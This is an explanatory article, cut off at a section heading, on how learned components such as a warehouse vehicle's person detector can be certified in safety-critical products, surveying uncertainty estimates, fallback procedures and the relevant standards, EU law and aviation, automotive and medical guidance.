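# Certifying machine learning components in safety-critical products: uncertainty estimates and fallback procedures

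## Why learned components are hard to certify

A learned component is a part of a product whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data instead of programming it line by line. Such components detect pedestrians in car camera images and help to read medical scans, and aviation researchers have built some that recognise runway signs. Before a product with a learned component goes on sale, it may need certification, which is a formal statement by an authority or an independent body that the product meets stated requirements. Engineers have decades of practice in producing the evidence needed to certify software that consists of written rules. Most of that practice assumes that a person can read the rules, and nobody can read a learned component that way.

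A product is safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study of machine learning in physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. Anti-lock brakes, ventilators and reactor shutdown systems all qualify. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and a product is safe when its risk is below what society tolerates for that use. The tolerated level can be very low. At the 2022 accident rate for commercial jets, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

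The committee's main finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers differ in their methods, standards and cultures, and that learned components will not be fit for such products until the two fields reconcile these differences. The study, published in October 2025, covers knowledge as of the end of 2024. It sets a research agenda, so manufacturers cannot certify anything against it, but it usefully describes what learned components still lack.

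### A warehouse vehicle

The example throughout is an invented driverless vehicle that carries pallets through a warehouse at 2 metres a second. It has a forward-facing camera, and a learned component classifies each picture as "clear" or "person ahead". One run of the model takes 12 milliseconds. The vehicle has 50 milliseconds to get from picture to decision, during which it travels 10 centimetres. That is enough time for four runs in a row, but not five.

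The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units with numerical weights. An algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. The model's task is classification, which means choosing one label from a fixed list. Estimating the distance to the person in metres would be regression, the prediction of a continuous quantity. The model bases each label on a probability distribution, which divides a total probability of 1 among the possible answers, such as 0.93 for "clear" and 0.07 for "person ahead".

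The developers need three separate sets of labelled images. The algorithm uses the training data to set the weights. The developers then use the calibration data to adjust the stated probabilities until they match observed frequencies, and use the test data only to measure the result. According to the National Academies committee, calibration takes comparatively little data, but those data must be as similar as possible to what the product will encounter in use.

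This is a relatively easy case, but the difficulties below still arise. The committee describes the surroundings of warehouse devices as reasonably predictable and those of cars as much less so.

### Standards, certificates and safety cases

A manufacturer who wants to sell the vehicle would probably begin with a standard. The European Union's regulation on standardisation (2024) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated use and that is not compulsory (though a law or contract may still require compliance). Conformity assessment checks whether the vehicle meets the requirements, whichever document they come from. *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), includes laboratory testing and inspection in this process. In certification, an independent body then gives written assurance that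 the vehicle meets the requirements.

A statement that the manufacturer signs itself is properly called a declaration. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry that reproduces the international vocabulary for these terms, cautions that such a statement conveys assurance but does not by itself give any legal guarantee, a point buyers tend to miss.

A safety case, by contrast, is an argument. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, describes it as structured reasoning, backed by evidence, that "a system is safe for a given application in a given environment". *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. A standard might prescribe a braking distance for the warehouse vehicle, but the safety case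 would have to explain why that distance is enough in these aisles, at this speed, with people who step out from behind racks.

### How ordinary software earns trust

The aviation software standard DO-178C applies the usual method in its strictest form. For example, one rule for the vehicle that involves no learning is that the controller cuts motor power within 20 milliseconds of the front bumper switch closing. A developer links this requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and links every line of code back to a requirement. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), this is meant to ensure that every line has a purpose and every requirement is addressed. Zietsman (2026) notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code without a requirement counts as a finding against the developer even if it works correctly.

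*Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) describes a second check, in which developers write tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, and then measure which parts of the code those tests executed. A part that never ran is a sign of a missing requirement or of behaviour that nobody specified. For the most critical code, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For a rule "stop if the bumper switch is closed or the battery door is open", three tests are enough: neither condition true, only the first true, and only the second true.

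All this works because the structure of the code corresponds to its behaviour. For example, a reviewer can point to the line that cuts the motor.

### Where the method stops working

A requirement such as "recognise a crouching person" cannot be traced to specific lines of code in a neural network. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) reviewed DO-178C objective by objective and found that this breaks the links between requirements and code. A network's behaviour depends on a large number of automatically tuned weights, and they consider it practically impossible to map particular weights to particular functions.

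Code coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, is weak evidence that a neural network works. A network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every picture, so a single random input can execute 100 percent of the code while providing almost no information about whether the network can detect people.

Learned components are hard to certify mainly because the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic", in the words of a European aviation study that Zietsman quotes. A developer who asks for a detector of people gets a component that meets the request on most of the examples. Zietsman also cites randomness, arguing that a fixed model may give different outputs for identical inputs because it samples its outputs. That is true of many language models, but a classifier with frozen weights and no sampling step will normally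 give the same answer to the same picture.

Developers can write a specification such as "detect every person within 5 metres", but nobody knows how to define a person in terms of pixels. The National Academies committee concludes that the training examples act as the specification, and that this specification will always be incomplete. A grey thumbnail of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera will ever produce, but the rest are still far too many to collect. Developers therefore have to assume that the network behaves sensibly between its examples, an assumption that the committee notes is difficult to satisfy for some learning algorithms.

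*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that large AI models draft candidate requirements from regulations, incident reports and expert knowledge, for people and formal checks to validate. This would help collect requirements that are scattered across existing sources, but it would not solve the problem of expressing requirements in terms of pixels.

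The third difficulty is that errors remain after training. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by specialists from the aircraft, rail and car industries, separate three sources:

- Approximation error: even the best weights for the chosen type of network would not reproduce the true rule exactly.
- Estimation error: the training pictures are only a sample, perhaps with few people kneeling.
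- Optimisation error: the training algorithm may settle on weights that are not the best available for those pictures.

Training usually balances these errors in favour of common cases, because its objective is a low average error. A model can also learn to rely on irrelevant features. The National Academies committee cites a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Some images also lack the information needed for a correct answer, for example when a rack blocks the camera's view.

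Nothing has broken in any of these cases. Classical safety engineering looks for faults, such as a severed wire or a coding mistake, and removes them or guards against them. The warehouse network can classify an occupied aisle as "clear" while every wire, chip and line of code works as designed. The car industry has a separate standard for hazards that arise without a fault. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) welcome its approach in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 217 papers, but object that it offers no strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar inputs or uncertainty.

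However, Dmitriev and colleagues also show that a network whose weights stay fixed in operation can meet every DO-178C objective at level D, the lowest level with any safety effect. They treat the trained network as a detailed design requirement, and the standard sets no objectives for such requirements at level D. The incompatibility therefore grows with the severity of the possible harm, which depends on how the product uses the network's output.

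### From a wrong answer to a harmed person

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) shows that the hazard created by a misread airport sign, and therefore the level required, depends on the product. The paper considers one function, recognising signs from an aircraft's camera, in three products. If the function only shows signs to a pilot who keeps looking out of the window, an error has minor effects and level D is enough. If it can trigger a cockpit warning or automatic braking, the level rises to C. If it feeds a system that taxis the aircraft without a pilot, the level is B or A.

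Comparisons between accuracy and safety targets often overlook their different units. The National Academies committee compares an image classifier's 97.0 percent accuracy, a figure from a 2019 paper, with a common safety requirement of an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Accuracy is measured per image, but in aviation the safety figure is measured per flight hour, as in the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation authority. The International Federation of Airworthiness adds that in the European rules for one class of vertical take-off aircraft, the 10⁻⁹ applies only to catastrophic failures, while minor ones may occur once in a thousand flight hours.

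The warehouse vehicle allows a fairer comparison. If it makes a decision every 50 milliseconds, it makes 72,000 an hour, and at 97 percent accuracy 2,160 of them are wrong. Many of these errors do little harm. A false "person ahead" causes a needless stop and perhaps a toppled load. During a false "clear" that lasts for one picture, the vehicle travels 10 centimetres. But errors cluster. If the network misses a kneeling worker once, it is likely to miss the worker again in the next picture, which looks almost the same, and the vehicle travels 2 metres during a second of repeated errors. If every error were catastrophic, meeting a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow about one error in 72 trillion pictures. Better training will not achieve that rate, and no test could confirm it. The committee's conclusion that the product has to be safer than its component therefore still holds after the change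 of units.

A system can also be unsafe when each component meets its specification. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) stresses that proving a component meets its specification does not establish how components will interact. Even if the network were right about the worker, the vehicle could still hit him if the planning software received the answer too late.

### A signal of doubt and a safe response

If errors will remain, the product needs a way to detect when one is likely. The National Academies committee asks for an uncertainty estimate for each input. The component must guarantee high accuracy when uncertainty is low, and the product must do something else when it is high. In that case the product "rejects" the prediction, meaning that it does not act on it, and switches to a fallback, which may be as simple as braking. A certifier therefore has to examine both the uncertainty estimate and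 the fallback.

For a situation in which a wrong answer is dangerous, the chance of an unsafe outcome is then at most

P(wrong and accepted) + P(rejected and fallback fails).

In a hypothetical example, a network processes 10,000 pictures of a person close ahead and wrongly classifies 100 of them as "clear". The uncertainty signal flags 95 of these errors, along with 400 of the 9,900 correct answers. Each flag triggers the brakes, which fail once in 1,000 uses. The five unflagged errors and about half a brake failure across the 495 flagged pictures give a total of 5.5 dangerous outcomes, compared with 100 without the signal and brakes. Nearly all the remaining danger comes from the five unflagged errors, so perfect brakes would only reduce the total to five.

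The committee also mentions adding sensors such as radar and lidar. In practice this often leads back to the same two demands, because disagreement between two channels is a sign of doubt. To reach level C, Dmitriev and colleagues ran two different networks side by side, trained on pictures from two different flight simulators. A monitor blocks the output if the networks name different signs or if the boxes they draw around the sign overlap too little. The researchers set the overlap threshold at 0.32 (shared area divided by combined area) so that the system would stay available more than 95 percent of the time. Choosing the threshold this way does not by itself limit how often both networks agree on a wrong answer, which is the number a certifier most needs.

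An uncertainty estimate can fail for the same reason as the prediction. The National Academies committee explains that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task, so it may fail to flag a new kind of object if what sets the object apart never varied in the training pictures. Nobody can check before deployment whether the pictures varied in all the ways that matter. The network might confidently output "clear" for a worker kneeling under a sheet of pallet wrap, and the brakes, however good, would never receive the command.

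## What certification schemes require

A certifier can demand more of the warehouse vehicle under a law than under a voluntary standard, because a manufacturer that breaks the law cannot sell the vehicle, while one that ignores the standard may only lose a customer. The documents that cover uncertainty in learned components most thoroughly have the least legal force.

### Law, means of compliance, standards and certificates

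Product law usually states what a product must achieve and leaves the method open. Aviation authorities can also write a special condition, a binding requirement for designs that the general rules did not foresee. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has consulted on one for machine learning because, according to its *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, the existing specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover the technology.

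An accepted means of compliance is a method that an authority has agreed in advance to treat as proof that a product meets a rule. DO-178C has this status for aircraft software. An applicant may propose another method but must persuade the authority that it is just as good. Harmonised standards play a similar role in European product law. European standards bodies write them at the European Commission's request, and authorities presume that a product built to such a standard meets the matching legal requirement.

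ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), publish full international standards only after broad agreement. They also issue technical specifications, which can contain requirements on subjects where agreement is still incomplete, and publicly available specifications, which meet urgent needs quickly. Their technical reports provide information but no requirements, so nobody can conform to them. Much of what ISO and IEC have published on the safety of learned components consists of these specifications and reports rather than full standards.

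A private certificate confirms that a product met the certifying company's own requirements. Its value depends on how good those requirements are and how competent the auditors are. A national accreditation body checks the auditors' competence for some schemes, but not yet for many AI schemes.

### The TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue

One of the most explicit sets of uncertainty requirements comes from a private certification scheme. TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection and certification company, began work on an audit catalogue for machine learning with Johannes Kepler University Linz in 2019 and published the first version in 2021. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) describe its current state in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*. Several of them work for TÜV AUSTRIA or its joint venture, so this is the certifier's account of its own scheme. They write that the scheme is not accredited and does not count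 as the conformity assessment required by the EU's AI Act. A certificate under the scheme means that the product met the catalogue's requirements.

The core of the catalogue is 13 sections of functional requirements, which cover a learned component from the first specification to operation. The manufacturer defines the application domain, derives minimum performance requirements from the risks, and tests statistically, on independent samples, whether the component meets them. The catalogue also covers software security, ethics and data privacy.

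The auditors require the manufacturer to choose an uncertainty estimation method that suits the application's data, evaluate it empirically, and use the estimates in the product. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a fallback for predictions with high uncertainty.

For the warehouse vehicle, the first demand means explaining why a method suits single camera pictures and a limit of 50 milliseconds. The second is difficult because nobody can look up the true uncertainty of a picture and compare it with the estimate. Developers have to test the estimates indirectly, for example by checking whether the pictures with high uncertainty are also the ones that the network misclassifies. The third demand rules out estimates that are computed but never used. Even an excellent uncertainty value would give the manufacturer little evidence for an auditor if the vehicle only sent it to a maintenance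 screen that nobody watches.

Schweighofer and colleagues set no numerical threshold for the quality of uncertainty estimates. An auditor can therefore reject a missing evaluation more easily than a mediocre result, unless the manufacturer has already set a minimum performance requirement for the estimates.

The requirements for out-of-distribution inputs are more specific. The manufacturer must list the abnormal scenarios and collect test data from each one. In the warehouse, these might include smoke, a fogged lens and a worker under pallet wrap. Developers set the detection threshold on one set of data and measure its performance on another, and the product needs a fallback for the inputs it detects. An auditor can check each of these steps, but only for the scenarios that the manufacturer anticipated.

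A separate section on failure handling calls for robust fallback strategies for unexpected inputs. The audits on which the catalogue is based revealed typical mistakes in failure handling, two of which directly concern the fallback.

The first problem is that manufacturers do not log fallback activations. Suppose the warehouse vehicle brakes 40 times in a shift because of high uncertainty. With a log, the developers might find that 31 of the stops happened beside the same reflective door, and collect more pictures there. Without a log, they know only that the vehicle stops often, and a frustrated operator may ask them to raise the uncertainty threshold everywhere.

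Manufacturers also do not evaluate input guardrails, the checks that run alongside the network and block unsuitable inputs, in isolation. Testing only the combined system can hide a weak guardrail. In an invented example, developers take 100 pictures through a dirty lens, each with a person ahead. The guardrail should reject all of them but rejects only 60, and the network recognises the person in 38 of the other 40. The product as a whole therefore fails on only 2 of the 100 pictures. After the developers retrain the network, it recognises the person in only 20 of those 40 pictures, so failures rise from 2 to 20 even though the guardrail is unchanged. Testing the guardrail separately would have shown from the start that it misses 40 percent of dirty-lens pictures.

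Auditors also find explanations used in place of uncertainty estimates. An explanation method might colour the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's answer. If the colours cover the worker's body, the picture looks reassuring, and some manufacturers present it to users as a sign of how far to trust the prediction. But the colours don't give the probability that the answer is wrong, and the network can be wrong even when the right part of the picture influenced it most.

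Schweighofer and colleagues do not report how often each mistake occurs, but fixing these problems requires no new research. A manufacturer could add a log and a separate guardrail test in a few weeks, and a certifier can already ask for both under any scheme.

### A specification for uncertainty alone

The German standards body DIN publishes a free, 46-page document called DIN SPEC 92005, *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (DIN, 2024). A DIN SPEC needs less agreement than a full German standard and is voluntary, so a certifier can use this one as a checklist but cannot insist on it unless a contract or another scheme refers to it.

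Clause 7 contains the requirements and recommendations, under twelve headings. The first, "system dependencies", and the last, "system integration", concern the product around the model. Between them, "situation awareness", "sources" and "factors" concern what the uncertainty depends on. A warehouse vehicle that reported the same 3 percent chance of error in bright light and in near darkness would lack situation awareness in the ordinary sense of the term. The 3 percent might be correct on average but of little use for deciding when to brake.

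The next two headings, "separation of concerns" and "agnosticism", are about design. Separation of concerns means giving different jobs to different parts of the software, and an agnostic method works with any model. One approach that fits both ideas is the uncertainty wrapper, a separate component around a finished model. It estimates the chance of error partly from outside information, such as weather or lighting. One of the document's two worked use cases applies a wrapper to traffic signs, and the other concerns a drone that combines sensor readings as it lands. Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* also recommends wrappers for implementing the requirements. Because the institute has published research on wrappers since 2019 and provided the deputy chairman of the group that wrote the document, a manufacturer has reason to treat the wrapper as one option among several.

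"Statistical confidence", "calibration" and "overconfidence" concern the quality of the uncertainty estimates. If the vehicle reports a 1 percent chance of error on each of 10,000 pictures, about 100 of the answers should be wrong. If 300 are wrong, the estimates are badly calibrated and overconfident. Overconfidence deserves its own heading in a safety document because it can lead to a death, whereas too much caution causes delays. An annex lists common metrics and correction methods for calibration.

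Two headings list interpretability, explainability, transparency and "human-understandability" as requirements, one for the results of uncertainty estimation and the other for the approach. For example, a safety engineer might understand the result "one error in 200 such pictures" but not how the software arrived at it.

DIN SPEC 92005 lists runtime monitoring among the applications of uncertainty estimates, but none of the twelve headings later in the document mentions a rejection threshold or a fallback. A manufacturer who follows the specification should get better estimates, but would need another document to specify what the vehicle does with them.

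An international version is in preparation as ISO/IEC TS 25223. The proposal, which the British standards body BSI published for comment as *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, has the same structure as the German document, with terminology in clause 3, requirements in clause 7 and use cases in annex C. It says the project is needed because training data often cannot represent the whole intended domain of use and existing AI standards do not cover uncertainty in detail. It also mentions the need for objectively verifiable criteria, which certifiers most lack.

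ISO/IEC registered the TS 25223 project on 6 August 2024 at stage 20.00, which means only that the committee has added it to its work programme. Its entry still showed that stage in June 2026. Drafting, comments and voting normally follow before publication at stage 60, so no manufacturer can claim conformity yet. DIN's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems* lists a joint group on functional safety and AI as responsible for the work, which should help connect uncertainty estimates with how a product responds to them.

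### The EU AI Act after the changes of 2026

The AI Act is binding law and applies across many kinds of product. Article 15, reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate", but provides for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

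Article 15 does not use the word "uncertainty". Under the article, technical redundancy may achieve robustness, and such solutions "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a fallback is permitted but not required in every system. A certifier has a stronger basis for asking for one in the requirement that high-risk systems be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If braking on high uncertainty is cheap and well understood, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that a vehicle without it meets that requirement. However, this argument rests on a general duty, and a manufacturer could answer it with a different safeguard, such as a laser scanner.

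The Act's preamble goes a little further, giving mechanisms that safely interrupt operation when certain anomalies occur as an example of a technical solution (*Recital 75*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties of their own. National authorities have begun to add detail. For instance, the *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a section on redundancy and backup plans.

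In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed these obligations, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 December 2027 for the other main group of high-risk systems, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

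A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a type before the deadline can also keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Whether a product keeps this exemption after its learned component is retrained depends on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

The date is the same for all regulated products, but the legal route differs. Article 15 will apply directly to one group, which includes medical devices. The Commission may still limit particular requirements where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. Cars and aircraft are in a second group, for which lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write each sector's rules.

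The warehouse vehicle's classifier is a safety component under the amended definition, because its purpose is to prevent injury and its failure would endanger people. But the amendment also moved machinery into the second group, so Article 15 will no longer apply to the classifier directly, even if it counts as high-risk. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding health and safety requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own standards for AI, a manufacturer may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act and gain the same presumption of conformity.

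EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by a French occupational-risk organisation, notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under that regulation, but its general safety requirements apply in full. At the end of 2026, the manufacturer must therefore already show that the vehicle does not run people over, although European law does not yet specify how to account for a learned component's uncertainty in that proof.

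### Aviation

Aviation has the most developed public guidance from a regulator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers "learning assurance" (evidence that a manufacturer built and tested a model properly), explainability, the definition of the conditions in which the model may operate, and the mitigation of remaining safety risks.

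Several objectives in Issue 2 relate to uncertainty, although EASA lists them under explainability. The applicant should design the system to monitor whether its inputs lie within the specified operating conditions and whether its outputs stay within specified limits of performance and confidence. The system should record the results, and users should have procedures for handling them. An applicant who met the recording objective would avoid at least part of the logging failure that TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors keep finding.

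Under risk mitigation, the applicant must decide whether the other evidence is sufficient or the system needs an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup system when the output becomes unreliable. Whether a fallback is needed therefore depends on the remaining risk, and the applicant must be able to justify leaving it out. This is stricter than the "may" of Article 15, although the concept paper is only guidance.

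The objectives leave the applicant to specify the confidence level below which an output is unacceptable. Aviation safety targets limit this choice, because the applicant must still show that the aircraft function fails no more often than is allowed for a failure of that severity.

EASA intended the concept paper to feed into general rules and acceptable means of compliance. The first formal step was NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment dated 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It is a proposal, so applicants can use it to anticipate the rules but cannot yet certify against it.

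Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal in 2026 would add the general framework to the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA (2026), a paper for a September 2026 conference, lists the agency's recent work, including a 3 June proposal for Issue 3 of the concept paper, but no second proposal. The conference paper also suggests questions that other authorities could put to applicants. These include whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions and how the applicant will detect degraded performance and changing data after deployment, but none calls for an uncertainty estimate for each prediction.

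Two industry bodies, the European EUROCAE and the American SAE, are jointly writing the detailed process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which was still a draft in October 2026. If authorities recognise the final text as they recognised DO-178C, applicants will have an accepted way to show compliance. Until then, applicants have to agree their evidence with the authority for each project, and special conditions like the British one give that agreement a legal basis.

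### Road vehicles

Carmakers work with two voluntary documents alongside binding vehicle rules, including UN regulations on automated driving. One of them, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The manufacturer tries to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to find enough of the unknown ones that the remaining risk is acceptable.

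If engineers discover that a pedestrian detector fails in low sun, ISO 21448 allows them to improve the detector, restrict the function so that it does not operate in low sun, or hand control to the driver. The last two are effectively fallbacks. But the vehicle can use them only if it recognises the situation, and the standard does not prescribe an uncertainty estimate for this purpose. Tambon and colleagues criticised this gap.

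ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from December 2024, addresses learned components more directly. It requires the manufacturer to derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle, and to support them with an argument based on data, design, testing and monitoring in operation. Uncertainty estimates can serve as evidence in that argument or as part of a runtime monitor. The manufacturer has to justify the choice of measures and the target values.

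Both documents therefore give an assessor good reason to ask why a detector has no procedure for handling uncertain detections, but neither specifies how uncertain a detection must be before the car should slow down.

### Medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether many medical devices may go on sale. The law requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. FDA guidance describes the evidence the agency recommends, but a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

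The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, which covers the whole life of a device, recommends that manufacturers report performance with confidence intervals, including for relevant groups of patients. These intervals show how precisely a test has measured average performance, whereas a fallback is triggered by uncertainty about an individual case. Suppose a device finds 282 of 300 brain haemorrhages in a test. Its measured sensitivity is 94 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 91 to 96 percent. That interval gives a doctor no information about whether a particular scan is an easy case or one of the 6 percent that the device misses.

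A second FDA document, finalised in December 2024, covers changes after approval. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future modifications, such as retraining with new data, and the tests and acceptance criteria that each new version must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The agency therefore sees the acceptance criteria before any change is made, although it does not set universal ones. This is a useful model for uncertainty thresholds, which developers may also have to adjust whenever they retrain a network.

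### Industrial functional safety

Industrial safety systems, such as the emergency stop on a press, follow the IEC 61508 family of standards, which sets numerical targets for four safety integrity levels. For a function in frequent use, level 2 corresponds to a rate between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per 10 million. These targets were written for hardware, and the standards control design errors through strict development methods that do not transfer easily to a trained network.

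ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect safety, and AI technologies by whether engineers can assure them with existing methods. Some neural networks fall into a middle class, for which existing standards are insufficient but additional measures may still reduce the risk enough. The architectures it describes include a conventional supervisor that keeps the AI's output within safe limits, and a detector that switches to a simpler backup. For the warehouse vehicle, the supervisor could be a rule that cuts the speed whenever a laser scanner detects something within 3 metres, regardless of the network's output.

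TR 5469 is a report, so it describes these designs but does not require them. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, should set requirements for them. The BSI proposal concludes that neither document considers uncertainty quantification in detail, and therefore proposes a separate specification.

### Who sets the numbers

The table compares each document's requirements. "Test" in the fourth column means a test of the uncertainty estimates, which is narrower than a test of the component's accuracy.

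| Document | Legal status | Uncertainty method | Test of the estimates | Numerical threshold | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue | Private certificate | Must suit the data | Required | Manufacturer derives it from risk | Required for detected abnormal inputs; an example of use for high uncertainty |
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Voluntary | Describes several | Has a heading on calibration | No heading | No heading; nearest is "system integration" |
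| AI Act, Article 15 | Law; for products from August 2028 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Appropriate" accuracy, which the provider declares | Permitted |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | Applicant chooses | Part of the applicant's evidence | Applicant specifies it | Needed if the remaining risk is too high |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Manufacturer sets acceptance criteria | One possible measure |
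| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Manufacturer justifies the choice | Part of the safety argument | Manufacturer derives it | One possible measure |
| FDA guidance | Non-binding | Not prescribed | Focuses on overall performance | Manufacturer proposes, FDA reviews | Depends on the device |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Informative only | Not prescribed | No requirement | No requirement | Describes designs |

None of these documents sets a numerical limit on how uncertain a prediction may be before the product must reject it. Critics can fairly object that this leaves the manufacturer to judge its own product. Because the manufacturer pays for every needless stop, it has a reason to choose a lenient threshold. Schweighofer and colleagues let the strictness of the statistical tests depend on how much residual risk the developers will accept, although in the warehouse most of that risk falls on the person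 kneeling in the aisle.

The usual argument against a fixed uncertainty threshold in a standard is that acceptable risk depends on the product. Dmitriev and colleagues' runway sign classifier needed a different level of assurance depending on whether it informed a pilot or steered the aircraft, so a single threshold for sign classifiers would have been too strict for one product or too lax for the other. A fixed threshold would also allow different error rates in different networks, because two networks can both output an uncertainty of 0.2 and have very different error rates at that value.

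The reply is right about the threshold, but it does not justify letting the manufacturer also set the tolerated rate of harm. Aviation authorities set that rate for each severity of failure, and IEC 61508 sets bands for industrial safety functions. Neither the rates nor the bands depend on the details of a particular network. A regulator could set a public rate for learned components and require manufacturers to derive their thresholds from it.

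For the warehouse vehicle, suppose the public limit were one dangerous failure in a million hours and the vehicle met a person in its path five times an hour. It could then fail dangerously in at most one encounter in 5 million. If the network gave a wrong answer with low uncertainty in one encounter in 2,000, some other protection would have to catch all but one in 2,500 of those cases, even if the brakes never failed. The manufacturer could lower the uncertainty threshold, add a laser scanner or reduce the speed, and the certifier could check how each change affected the calculation. The certifier could not do this if the manufacturer's safety file described the threshold only as "appropriate to the risk".

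## The certified domain and the performance claim

The calculation for the warehouse vehicle assumed that the network gives a wrong answer with low uncertainty in one encounter in 2,000. That rate has meaning only for a specified set of encounters. Suppose the network misses 1 percent of people in well-lit aisles and 10 percent in a dim loading bay. The same network then misses 1.9 percent of people overall at a site where 90 percent of encounters happen in the aisles, and 5.5 percent at a site where half happen in the bay.

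The accuracy of uncertainty estimates also depends on the mix. Suppose that, among all the pictures for which the network outputs a 2 percent chance of error, 1 percent of the answers are wrong in the aisles and 11 percent in the bay. At the site with few bay encounters, 2 percent are wrong overall, as estimated. At the other site, 6 percent are wrong, so the same estimates are overconfident by a factor of three.

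Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks became common. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) pointed out that a program's reliability always means its reliability in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures a classifier against an operational profile, a probability distribution that describes how people will use the product. The classifier's reliability depends on the probability that it mislabels an input drawn at random from that profile.

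### The three parts of a domain definition

A certifier can ask for that distribution in writing. Schweighofer and colleagues require a "stochastic application domain definition", so named because it includes a random sampling procedure. It has three parts, shown here for the warehouse vehicle:

- Use and operating conditions: the vehicle carries pallets at up to 2 metres a second in indoor warehouses, where workers may walk, crouch or kneel in its path.
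- Technical input requirements: the camera is a stated model at a stated height, with a fixed resolution, a clean lens and a minimum light level.
- Sampling procedure: the tester picks a customer site at random, then a shift at that site, then one encounter from that shift.

An informed reader can use the operating conditions and the technical requirements to decide whether the vehicle may operate in a particular building. The reader needs the sampling procedure to interpret a measured error rate, and another laboratory needs it to repeat the measurement.

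Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches in painted metal parts. The factory makes 80 percent blue parts and 20 percent red ones, and the system labels 80 percent of the test parts correctly. If the testers drew parts at random from production, the system may have labelled every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If they drew equal numbers of each colour, the system must have labelled at least 60 percent of the red parts correctly, because the blue parts can account for at most 50 of the 80 percentage points. A system that is right on all blue parts and 60 percent of red ones would score 92 percent on a random sample from production.

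A random sample of what the system will see in the factory estimates how often it will err there. Testing equal numbers of each colour ensures that the rare colour is adequately represented, but may give it too much weight in the overall error rate. The choice depends on what the manufacturer wants to claim, so the claim has to include the sampling plan.

People will still interpret the written definition differently, for example on whether "indoor warehouse" includes a covered loading ramp. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a standard from product liability law and interpret the definition as an average informed user would. Borderline cases remain open to dispute, but their audits have also found clearer mistakes. Some manufacturers test only on data from German-speaking countries and then sell across Europe, or imitate difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of photographing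 them.

A manufacturer can also lower the error rate by shrinking the domain. Excluding the loading bay is legitimate as long as the vehicle stays out of the bay or can detect that it has left its domain. There are separate methods for detecting this.

### From tolerated harm to a required number

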